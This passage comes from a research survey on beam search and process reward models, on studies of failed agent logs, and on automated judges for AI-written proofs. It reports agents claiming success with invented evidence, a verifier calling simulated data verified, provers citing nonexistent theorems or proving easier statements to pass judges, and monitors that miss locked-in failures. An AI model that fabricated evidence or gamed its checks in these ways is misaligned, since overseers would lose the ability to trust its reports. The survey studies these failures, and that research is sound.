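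| Model and budget | Best-of-N | Standard guided search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Standard guided search did no better than best-of-N in three of these four cases, but maximin search beat both in all four. It added only about 0.3% to the running time with the smaller budget.

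Joo and Klabjan report an average relative gain in accuracy of 17% to 35% over standard guided search, but this depends heavily on the AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. With Phi-3.5-mini and 16 solutions, for example, accuracy on AIME 2024 doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is little more than one extra problem. Averages calculated from the accuracies they list are also smaller, from 3% to 28% depending on the model and budget. On GSM8K and MATH-500, where the results are more reliable, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4.

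Joo and Klabjan also added artificial noise to the scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered the accuracy of standard search by 12.7% and that of maximin search by 1.4%. This noise was independent for each score, so variety among the surviving paths seems to protect against independent errors as well as the shared errors they designed the formula to handle.

### Guided search against simpler selection

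Most users want one answer, so its accuracy matters more to them than coverage. Cinquin and colleagues compared the accuracy of the final answers from several kinds of search, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a process reward model from the same developers. Best-of-N with eight solutions averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but beam search and Monte Carlo tree search generated considerably more text than best-of-N.

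The methods that relied most on the early scores did worse. A search that always expanded the highest-scored partial solution averaged 46.0%. Keeping only the best continuation at each step gave 71.6% when the model wrote 6 candidates and 71.2% when it wrote 20. Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank among the searches, which Cinquin and colleagues attribute to its using scores only from finished solutions. The scores were also less reliable on problem sets the scorer had not seen in training.

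This result counts less against search than Yu and colleagues' coverage figures do. When the system has to choose one answer, repeated sampling loses much of its advantage because the same imperfect scorer has to pick out the right solution. Search still gained nothing from its extra computation, though the study covers only one model and one scorer.

Dalal and colleagues varied the scorer while keeping the model and the search the same. One scorer was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it, and the other was a trained process reward model. The experiments used 5,975 questions from ten subjects and beam widths from 1 to 4. At width 4, the search keeps four of up to 16 candidate paths.

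| Model | Perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Process reward model, width 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

Scoring paths by perplexity did not help and may have done harm, although the losses are not much larger than the margins of error. In one biology question, the search chose a path that scored −3.0405 and led to a wrong answer over one that scored −3.0496 and led to the right answer. The top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections on biology questions. A developer can check for such small differences without knowing the right answers.

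The trained scorer helped all three models, and the weakest model gained most. But the comparison is with a single attempt, which uses far less computing. It shows that a better scorer makes search more useful, but it doesn't show that search beats independent attempts that use the same amount of computing.

Larger models can also lose accuracy when the beam gets wider. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 and of QwQ-32B dropped sharply beyond a width of two. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, it levelled off or declined.

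On open-ended tasks, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a language model to rate the potential of partial responses from 0 to 100. Beam search improved with larger budgets and beat a single direct response in most comparisons. But it did worse than a direct response for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, while best-of-N improved steadily as the number of responses grew.

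### When pruning wins

Pruning helps on long problems if the scores are good enough, because checking every step can take far fewer attempts than checking only the finished answer, as in Botta and colleagues' example. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* proves a version of this for searches that rank partial solutions by the model's own probabilities. The number of samples needed to keep the best solution in the search grows polynomially with length, while the guarantees for best-of-N may require exponential growth.

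The theorem requires the right path to be clearly more probable than every rival at every length. Without this condition, a search that keeps one path will in some cases delete the best solution at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. In a simulation, beam search remained accurate as problems got longer, while the methods based on complete solutions quickly got worse. But perplexity, which is also based on the model's own probabilities, gave no benefit in Dalal and colleagues' tests, so the condition probably often fails on real questions.

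Some 2026 systems do beat independent attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching a collection of documents, and trained a value model on the agent's own attempts. The system ran many separate search trees, with two branches at each step, and took a vote weighted by the value model's scores. It reached 70.4% on a set of questions with short factual answers, above the level where repeated sampling stopped improving. The vote worked better than choosing the single highest-scored answer. Because the trees are separate, a bad deletion in one affects only that tree's vote.

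Gambit, the method in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), limits the scorer's influence in each round. It runs many long chains of reasoning in parallel. At intervals it removes a few with the lowest average scores and replaces them with new branches from the best ones. It branches from a chain only after the chain reaches a minimum length, because early scores are unreliable. On one hard AIME problem, 6.2% of 64 independent attempts were right, compared with 87.5% of 64 continuations from the best-scored partial solution.

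Gambit used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than independent attempts. It also beat methods that remove weak chains without replacing them, by up to 6.7 points on the 2024 HMMT and 3.3 on the 2025 AIME. If each set has the usual 30 problems, these gains equal two problems on the HMMT and one on the AIME. On the hard AIME problem, branching from a single wrong chain would have produced 64 continuations of the same mistake. To reduce this risk, Gambit keeps a large pool of chains and replaces only a few at a time.

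Another way to limit the damage from a bad score is to give low-scored steps some chance of surviving. In Fadeeva, Li and colleagues' *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), the model proposes one step at a time, and the system accepts it with a probability based on two scores. One estimates whether the step is correct and the other whether the solution will succeed from there. The second score is needed because a step can be correct but useless, for example if it only restates the problem. In the simplest version, a step with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 has a 40% chance of acceptance. If the system rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, weighted by their scores.

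The system builds several solutions independently in this way and takes a majority vote, so no solution can eliminate another. Fadeeva and colleagues found it more accurate on average than beam search and score-weighted voting on five sets of mathematics, science, common-sense and logic problems, using models with at most four billion parameters. Even at the weakest setting they tested, the random choice after five rejections decided about 46% of the steps.

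Better scorers improve ordinary beam search as well. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trained a process reward model that beat a value model by 4.9% on both of its mathematics sets when the search considered 48 candidates per step. The advantage was especially clear with many candidates, as expected for a less noisy scorer under the extreme-value argument. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a scorer that writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict. In beam search on 100 MATH-500 problems, accuracy was about 5 points higher with this scorer than with a conventional one built from the same model. Averaging four of its assessments added more than another 5 points.

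Written reasoning can also make a scorer build on its own mistakes. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that after their scorer judged one step incorrect, it was more likely to judge the following steps incorrect too. Wrongly rejecting one early step could therefore lower the scores of all later steps, making a beam search that uses those scores more likely to delete the path.

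## What the logs of failed agent runs show

Researchers have to read an agent's whole log and decide afterwards where the run went wrong, because nothing in the log marks the moment when the last good path disappears, as a deletion does in beam search. But the logs record mistakes that agents made on their own while doing realistic work.

### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues studied agents that type commands into a command line and read the output. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, whose tests check only the final state of the computer. Running seven models in three scaffolds on 89 tasks produced 1,794 complete runs, with more than 63,000 steps in total. Of these, 610 runs succeeded and 1,184 failed.

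The researchers marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the lock-in, and the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message. Half of the runs had made the decisive error by step 7 and had locked in by about step 12. Among runs that showed a visible sign, the first appeared at a median of about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The medians for error and lock-in are five steps apart, but the median time between the two within a run was one step. The figures differ because this gap varied widely between runs. The agent had no step in which to recover in 39% of the failed runs, and more than ten steps in 20% (239 runs). A check every ten steps would therefore probably come too late for most of these errors.

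In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder where the program Git keeps a history of changes. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, which the agent took as success, but the agent was still in the starting folder. The search had probably found nothing, in which case the command would stay in the same folder without reporting an error.

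At step 6 the agent ran a Git command to start a new branch and again saw no output. Git normally reports an error outside a repository, but the published log shows none. Zhao and colleagues place the lock-in at this step because the agent never questioned its location again. It spent steps 7 to 22 writing every page in the wrong folder, and none of those steps produced an error. At step 23 it tried to record the files in Git, which reported that the folder was not a repository.

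The agent was its own judge in this run, and its reading of the empty output was a false acceptance. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake. A reviewer who looked only at the pages would probably have missed it, because the pages may have been fine. Even after the lock-in, another agent that saw the message at step 23 might have found the repository and moved the pages there.

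### False premises and ignored signals

False premises, meaning unverified assumptions about the task or the computer, were the largest single cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%. Missing knowledge caused 24.0%, and neglecting a stated requirement caused 14.9%. Zhao and colleagues classify 57.9% of the decisive errors as misuse of information available to the agent, and this was the largest category in each of the 21 combinations of model and scaffold.

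In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a specified location and set its permissions. Its first command used `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, and returned an error because `sudo` could not be found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command was meant to create the folder without `sudo` and, if that worked, use `sudo` to add a group of users. It returned the same error, which could happen only if the agent had created the folder.

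The agent took the message as another refusal and built the folder somewhere else. Finally, it checked the permissions there, and they were all correct. This check relied on the earlier mistake, like a check of the division in the customer example.

Mistakes were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Error signals were about as frequent in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one signal before lock-in during 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on an error than on whether the error is visible.

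The measure of responses probably exaggerates this difference. A response at any step counts in a successful run, because the run never locks in, but a failed run often locks in before the first visible sign, so the agent has nothing to respond to in time. Successful recoveries were also shorter than failed attempts (a median of 5 steps versus 12), but perhaps only because their errors were easier.

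Most agents kept working after lock-in. The table shows what they mainly did and how much of the wasted work each behaviour accounts for.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
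| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem wasted the most steps. They had noticed a fault but misjudged its cause, so their repairs left the original mistake in place. Agents invented evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, including runs where this was not their main behaviour. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in. A judge that reads only the agent's final report is therefore likely to approve many of these runs.

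### A monitor that reads the run as it happens

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures in progress. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a run, without the outcome, and had it judge whether the run had already locked in. The test used 2,659 partial logs from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

The monitor identified 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given only the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

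Knowing the requirements helped most in catching mistakes that otherwise look normal. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for neglected requirements and from 15% to 32% for false premises. It rose only from 38% to 42% for problems with the computer itself, because error messages usually reveal these anyway.

Monitoring was harder than labeling, because the people who set the labels could read the whole run. In the website example, the log contained no error message at the lock-in step. A monitor could have prompted the agent to confirm its location, but the output alone did not show that the location was wrong.

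### Evidence that nobody acted on

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the information needed to correct a mistake was already in the log. The study covered 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that required web searches or calculations. Of these runs, 59 used CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of specialist agents. Another 29 used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The other seven came from a mixture of systems.

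Claude read each log and identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the log before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

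Contrary evidence is easier to find when one knows that the answer is wrong. Longer logs also have more places to look for it, and 90% of the long Magentic-One runs contained some, compared with 64% of the shorter CaptainAgent runs. The study includes no successful runs, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore apparent contradictions and still get the right answer.

An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the false belief or faulty data. Four removed part of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that its agents were stuck in a loop, but the new plan typically changed the next action and kept the belief that had caused the loop.

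The sample contains no complete corrections partly because it includes only failed runs. If a response had removed the false belief, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. This applies to the 71% of successful command-line runs that recovered from an error. The 95 failures can therefore be used to study how responses go wrong, but not to estimate how often they work.

A small model by Wang and colleagues illustrates how much repairing errors matters. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of acquiring one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% survive. The error, failure and repair rates are invented, and fewer runs would survive if errors became entrenched, because the chance of repairing an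 error would fall as it aged.

### How much a restored state would help

Claude also judged that restoring the agents' own state to the point just before the fault would have been a sufficient remedy in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it. In the other four, the fault had spread to information shared between agents, which restoring one agent's state would not correct.

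Restoring an agent's earlier state also does not undo its effects on other systems. Wang and colleagues describe another run, in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. Returning to an earlier point in the conversation would have let the agent ask again, but its account would still have had the wrong name.

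According to Claude's annotations, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the mistake in 74% of the runs. Checking beliefs against the files or websites they concerned could have helped in 43%. Of the remedies, a rule against storing any claim without a source most often addressed the fault directly.

Nobody reran the agents with these remedies, so the percentages are opinions about what might have worked. The 74% may be much too high for a real judge, since Zhao and colleagues' monitor could also read the log up to that point and missed most failures. Trials in which researchers roll back or restart agents provide better evidence about what restoring a state can achieve.

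### What the approving judges missed

In 44 of the 95 runs, a verification step approved something wrong. The table shows where the underlying mistakes came from and gives an invented example of each, using the customer count.

| Source of the mistake | Runs | Example from the customer count | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 16 | The agent sees repeated account numbers but counts every row | The number of distinct accounts |
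| Invented fact or result | 16 | The agent reports removing duplicates but never does so | The record of commands |
| Faulty handoff | 6 | The manager asks another agent for revenue per row | The user's original request |
| Misread or overlooked result | 4 | A query returns 1,000 and the agent writes 1,200 | The output of the query |
| Defective task description | 2 | The user gives the wrong definition of a customer | A question to the user |

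A judge that saw only the final report and checked the division could approve all five. A second judge with the same information would probably do the same. A judge needs different evidence to catch each mistake, and the label "incorrect verification" does not indicate which evidence is needed.

Faulty handoffs are especially hard to catch later. In 20% of the CaptainAgent runs, the fault occurred at the start, mostly because the manager gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task altogether. A judge that compares the answer with the manager's version can then approve an answer to the wrong question, because the team did what the manager asked.

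Plausible wrong values are also harder to notice than explicit errors. In an experiment by Kraishan that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit error from a tool in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A count of 1,200 customers and the empty output in the website example are both plausible wrong values.

### Whether the labels identify causes

The two log studies differ in how carefully they assigned labels. For the command-line runs, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each failed run and decided every label. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But if both reviewers started from the same draft, that may explain some of their agreement.

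Wang and colleagues did not have a person check Claude's labels against the runs, but they compared 88 of the labels with existing human labels of the decisive step. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Many of the earlier choices are compatible with the human labels, because Claude looked for the step where the false belief began, while the human annotators looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run.

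The human labels can also be misleading. In 26 of the collection's 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labellers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25. The agents had made mistakes too, but the crash ended any chance of correcting them. About half of the Magentic-One runs that Claude labelled ended this way.

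Repairing an early error and rerunning the agent tests cause more directly. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the step that contained the first error, then let the agent continue. One model judge confirmed that the first error was gone, and another checked whether a later error still appeared. If the later error disappeared often enough, they treated the first error as a cause of it.

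All tool outputs in the rerun were kept the same as in the original run. This isolates the agent's reasoning, but it removes one of the main ways mistakes become entrenched. Even if the repaired step counted distinct customers, a later query would still return results based on the original figure of 1,200. The test also compares each rerun with an original run that contained the later error, so the error might be missing from some reruns by chance rather than because of the repair.

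All of this evidence comes from models much less capable than those of late 2026. The seven models in the command-line study included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their success rates ranged from 19% to 45% depending on the scaffold. Newer agents can complete much longer tasks, so their decisive errors may come later than step 7. Missing knowledge may also cause a smaller share of their errors, which would make false premises a larger share. Neither study tests these two possibilities.

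### Inherited results in data analysis

The design of LongDS-Bench helps explain why Xu and colleagues found so many cascade errors, in which a correct step uses an earlier wrong result. On average, a request depends directly on 2.9 earlier ones, the earliest of which is 11.3 requests back.

In this test, the user makes the next request without a judge explicitly approving the earlier results, and the agent continues from what it has. The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.5% of the requests correctly, averaged over the tasks.

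Agents had particular trouble when users asked them to return to an earlier version of an analysis. Their average accuracy was 22.2% on these requests, compared with 32.2% on requests that revised a definition and 44.4% on requests that established something new. The agents did not need to discover that something was wrong, because the user had asked for the earlier version. But a request to go back can only come after the analysis has changed, so part of the difference may be because these requests come later in the task.

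Taking more steps did not guarantee better results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 170 steps per task and scored 41.6%, while GPT-5.4 averaged 69 and scored 43.5%. Claude may have used the extra steps to do new work instead of checking old results.

Resetting the code environment slightly helped weak runs and harmed strong ones, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Xu and colleagues tried the reset only with GPT-5.4, and they grouped tasks by the agent's accuracy without a reset. A second run with no reset would probably show some of the same pattern, because unusually good or bad runs tend to be followed by more typical ones. Measuring the effect of the reset itself would require comparing it with a second run without one.

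Passing work from one model to the next can reduce unsupported claims. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had models answer general-knowledge questions in sequence, each seeing all the earlier answers. In chains of three models, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models may have removed some correct facts along with the unsupported claims.

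Later models could check these claims against their own knowledge, but an agent that inherits a figure from a company's customer table has to go back to the data to check it. This may be why errors shrank in one setting and spread in the other, although the two studies also used different models and measures.

### Mistakes stored in memory

Some agents keep records of finished tasks and use them as examples when a similar task comes up. A wrongly approved run can then affect many later tasks. If an agent counts 1,200 customers, including duplicates, and stores the run as a success, it may reuse the same method the next quarter and count duplicates again.

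*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four rules for adding records to memory. One agent answered questions about hospital records by writing code, another planned short driving paths, and a third identified attacks in network traffic. All three mostly used GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

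| Rule for adding records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add runs that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add runs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing new, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. Using the answer key to select which runs to store gave the best results for all three agents. Xiong and colleagues call this human evaluation, but it is a simulation that represents a nearly perfect judge.

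The model judge lowered the driving agent's success rate below that of an agent with a fixed memory, but nearly doubled the accuracy of the hospital agent. The final memory sizes give an estimate of how many failed runs the judge let into memory. The driving agent's memory gained 981 records, but the agent succeeded on only about 740 tasks, so at least 240 of the new records came from failed runs. For the hospital agent, more than half of the new records must have come from wrong answers.

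The hospital agent's improvement shows that a memory can be useful even when many of its records are wrong. Its judge was very simple and approved a run for storage whenever the agent itself signalled that the task was complete. The driving judge could approve any path that generally moved towards the goal and avoided collisions, while the final score required the path to stay close to a reference path. Some of the "failures" the judge approved may therefore have been acceptable driving.

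The agents tended to imitate what they retrieved. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the new output tended to resemble the stored output. Similar tasks often have similar answers anyway, so this correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copied the records.

Xiong and colleagues got better evidence from a further test, in which they gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored outputs with the correct paths. The agent did better with the corrected examples, and the gap grew over time when the memory had stored every run or only those the model judge approved. In another test, they added random errors to the initial records and stored nothing new. Performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, so wrong records can do harm even if the agent never adds more.

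Deleting bad records could in principle undo the damage. Xiong and colleagues deleted any record that the agent had retrieved several times with poor average results. When they scored those results against the correct answers, all three agents improved, and the network-attack agent rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the model judge scored them, the hospital agent improved by less than a point, while the driving agent fell from 37.0% to 34.0% and the network-attack agent from 60.7% to 53.1%.

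The model judge was deciding whether to delete records it had approved earlier. If it accepts a faulty method once, it is likely to accept later runs that copy the method, and those approvals make the original record look useful. It can also reject good runs and so delete the records that helped produce them.

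## Case reports from systems that write proofs and do research

People who build or test an AI system can sometimes identify the exact mistake it approved and why. One such case can prove that a failure happens and show how, but *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can't establish how often the failure happens, which systems share it or whether better engineering would remove it. Builders also choose which cases to publish. Mathematical proofs make especially useful cases because a long proof can depend entirely on one early claim, and experts can usually agree on whether that claim is true.

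### Provers that check their own work

QED is an open-source system that tries to prove unsolved mathematical statements without human help. An, Ye and colleagues (*QED*, 2026) describe seven failures they saw when they gave research problems to the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They designed a countermeasure for each.

In the first failure, a model that wrote and checked a proof in the same session tended to accept its own argument. An and colleagues then had the same model judge in a new session, without the shared context, but it still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. A new session may therefore stop a model from favoring its own text, but it doesn't remove the blind spots that two copies of the model share.

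In several of the other failures, models submitted flawed proofs that the judge could approve. Models cited theorems that did not exist, or wrote "clearly" at the hardest step and spent pages on the easy ones. Some changed a quantifier or added an assumption, and so proved an easier theorem than the one in the question. A single judge checking for all of these problems at once missed important faults.

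In QED, the judge sees only the problem and the finished proof. A first check compares the proved claim word by word with the original problem, looks up every citation, and tests whether the subgoals together imply the theorem. Only a proof that passes goes on to a step-by-step check. The prover must also write out its hardest original steps in full and tag them, which shows the judge where to look.

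For harder problems, QED uses one agent to write a plan of intermediate claims and another to write the proof. When a proof fails, a third agent decides whether to revise the proof, revise the plan or write a new plan. Without this choice, a prover could rewrite a proof many times while the fault remained in the plan. For one of its successful proofs, about a random walk, QED replaced its first plan completely.

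Experts contributed 18 research projects, and QED solved five of them for about $50 to $1,000 each. In the runs where GPT-5.5 was the judge, it accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and the experts later accepted all 17. An and colleagues call the share of approved proofs that were wrong the false-positive rate, and report it as zero. With only 17 approvals, the true share could be as high as 16%. The paper gives no expert verdicts on the 197 rejected proofs, so the rate of false rejection is unknown.

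QED can combine provers and judges from different companies, but each successful run used one model in both roles, so these results don't show that mixing models removes shared blind spots. Separate sessions and narrower checks may have made the same-model judge reliable, or GPT-5.5 may be a better judge than the models in the early attempts. An and colleagues tested the system with parts removed on only two problems. Without the tags for hard steps, the prover worked out the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half. When it had no separate plan, it kept changing its strategy and never finished.

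### What "no fault found" establishes

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to judge proofs and then used the judge to train a prover. Mathematicians first scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The judge had to list a proof's faults and predict the score. If the experts' score was *s* and the judge's was *s*′, the judge earned

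1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Under this reward scheme, the judge could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. The average quality of the first judge's reports, as rated by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second check made the first judge's objections more truthful, but the accuracy of the first judge's scores stayed the same, so it was no better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

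For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its reviews, and writes a new proof from every pair. The search ends after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 of its reviews. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, and every problem they counted as fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 reviews.

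Sixty-four clean reviews are evidence only against faults that the judge can detect. If the judge notices a certain kind of fault in 20% of readings, and the readings are independent, the chance that it misses the fault 64 times in a row is less than one in a million. But a fault that it never notices will pass every time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a similar method for economic theory, gives the example of a flawed lemma that both the prover and the judge accept.

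In an invented example, 50% of proofs are right and always pass, 45% have a fault the judge sometimes misses, and 5% have a fault it can't see. Of the proofs that pass one review, 55% are right. Of those that pass 64 reviews, 91% are right, and further reviews by the same judge cannot raise that figure.

Rewriting a proof until some version passes weakens the evidence further. If the judge notices a fault in only 5% of readings, a proof with that fault has about a 4% chance of passing all 64 readings. Among 100 such proofs, the chance that at least one passes is 98%, and Shao and colleagues' search can generate more than 8,000 proofs for one problem. The same selection effect favours overrated candidates in beam search.

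A missed fault can also affect the judge's own training. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without human help, marking a proof as correct if no review found a fault that the second judge confirmed. The second judge rechecked only objections, so a fault that every review missed would enter the training data as correct mathematics, and the next judge would learn to approve it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, so such errors were probably uncommon in their data.

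In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) built a judge that rewrites a solution as a series of small changes and requires a stated reason for each. On 185 expert-level questions, it certified 105 answers, of which 96 were right. Model judges that gave one overall verdict were about as accurate when they approved a similar number of answers, but they made mistakes on different problems. Adding a second check that works differently may therefore catch more errors than adding another judge of the same kind.

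An answer that survives a challenge is not always more likely to be right. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one model answered 513 difficult multiple-choice questions and another challenged its answers. When the two models were from the GPT and Gemini families, 73.5% of the right first answers survived unchanged, compared with 36.9% of the wrong ones. With Claude Sonnet and Haiku, 25.0% of the right answers survived, compared with 32.1% of the wrong ones. The challenger may have lacked the knowledge to question the difficult claims.

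### One false claim followed by valid steps

*First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions from mathematicians' own research, whose answers they had not yet published. The mathematicians also explained what went wrong in AI models' answers. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) used these explanations to classify the failures.

The first question concerns μ, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. Suppose one adds a fixed smooth function to every field, which shifts the distribution. Two distributions are equivalent if they give zero probability to the same events. The question is whether μ and its shifted version are equivalent, and the answer is no. A model answered yes with an argument that goes roughly like this:

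1. μ is equivalent to μ₀, a simpler distribution called the Gaussian free field.
2. The shifted μ is therefore equivalent to the shifted μ₀.
3. By a known theorem, the shifted μ₀ is equivalent to μ₀.
4. The shifted μ is therefore equivalent to μ.

The only faulty step is the first line. Lines 2 and 4 are also false, but they follow validly from it. The model called the first line "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and gave no proof or source. A judge that checks whether each line follows from the earlier ones would approve the other three, just as it would approve the division of 60,000 by 1,200.

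Checking citations would not have caught this mistake, because the model cited no source for it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the questions, and all eight were wrong. The researchers found no citation that they could confirm was invented, but every proof depended on at least one important claim that the model had not justified.

They also tried to find such claims automatically. A program searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a model then judged whether each flagged claim needed support. All five claims the model confirmed were real problems, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In most of the other proofs, Gemini had applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold, without using any of the phrases the program searched for. The sample is tiny and the model was older and smaller, so these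 results show only that the method can miss an unsupported claim.

Some wrong proofs contain no false step. Asked about smoothing a surface with corners, a model correctly showed that the surface can be smoothed near each corner, but it never showed that the smoothed pieces fit together. A judge that checks each step has nothing to reject in such a proof unless it also checks for missing steps.

Newer systems do much better on problems of this kind. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, on ten new First Proof problems in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine. The scoring also penalised poor self-assessment, since a wrong proof could earn a negative score while a blank answer earned zero (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). One system, Siege, left five problems blank and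 solved three of the other five.

### Requiring support for every step

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a judge that approves a step only if it can support the step, whereas most judges approve a proof if they find no fault in it. The judge splits the proof into small steps, writes a more detailed derivation of each, and lists what the derivation takes from the proof itself and what it takes from outside. Every outside result needs an exact statement and either a proof or a precise source.

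Each step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" only when it has all this support. To call a step "flawed", the judge must name a specific error and confirm it on a second look. If the judge makes no progress in five consecutive attempts, it rejects the proof even though it has found no error. Under these rules, the "fundamental result" in the field theory proof should stay open, because no sound source would support it.

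Sun tested the judge on 21 AI-written proofs, 11 right and 10 wrong, for First Proof questions. On a wrong proof, a judge also had to locate an error to get credit. The table shows averages over three trials.

| Judge | Right proofs rejected (of 11) | Wrong proofs accepted (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 2.67 | 2.33 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 3.67 | 2 | 15.33 |
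| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, support required for each step | 3 | 0 | 18 |

The strict judge got as many verdicts right as the one that read sentence by sentence, with one fewer false acceptance and one more false rejection. That is an improvement when later work will build on the proof, but the difference is only one proof in each direction. The strict judge accepted none of the ten wrong proofs, but its true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 26%, and repeating the trial on the same ten proofs does little to narrow that range.

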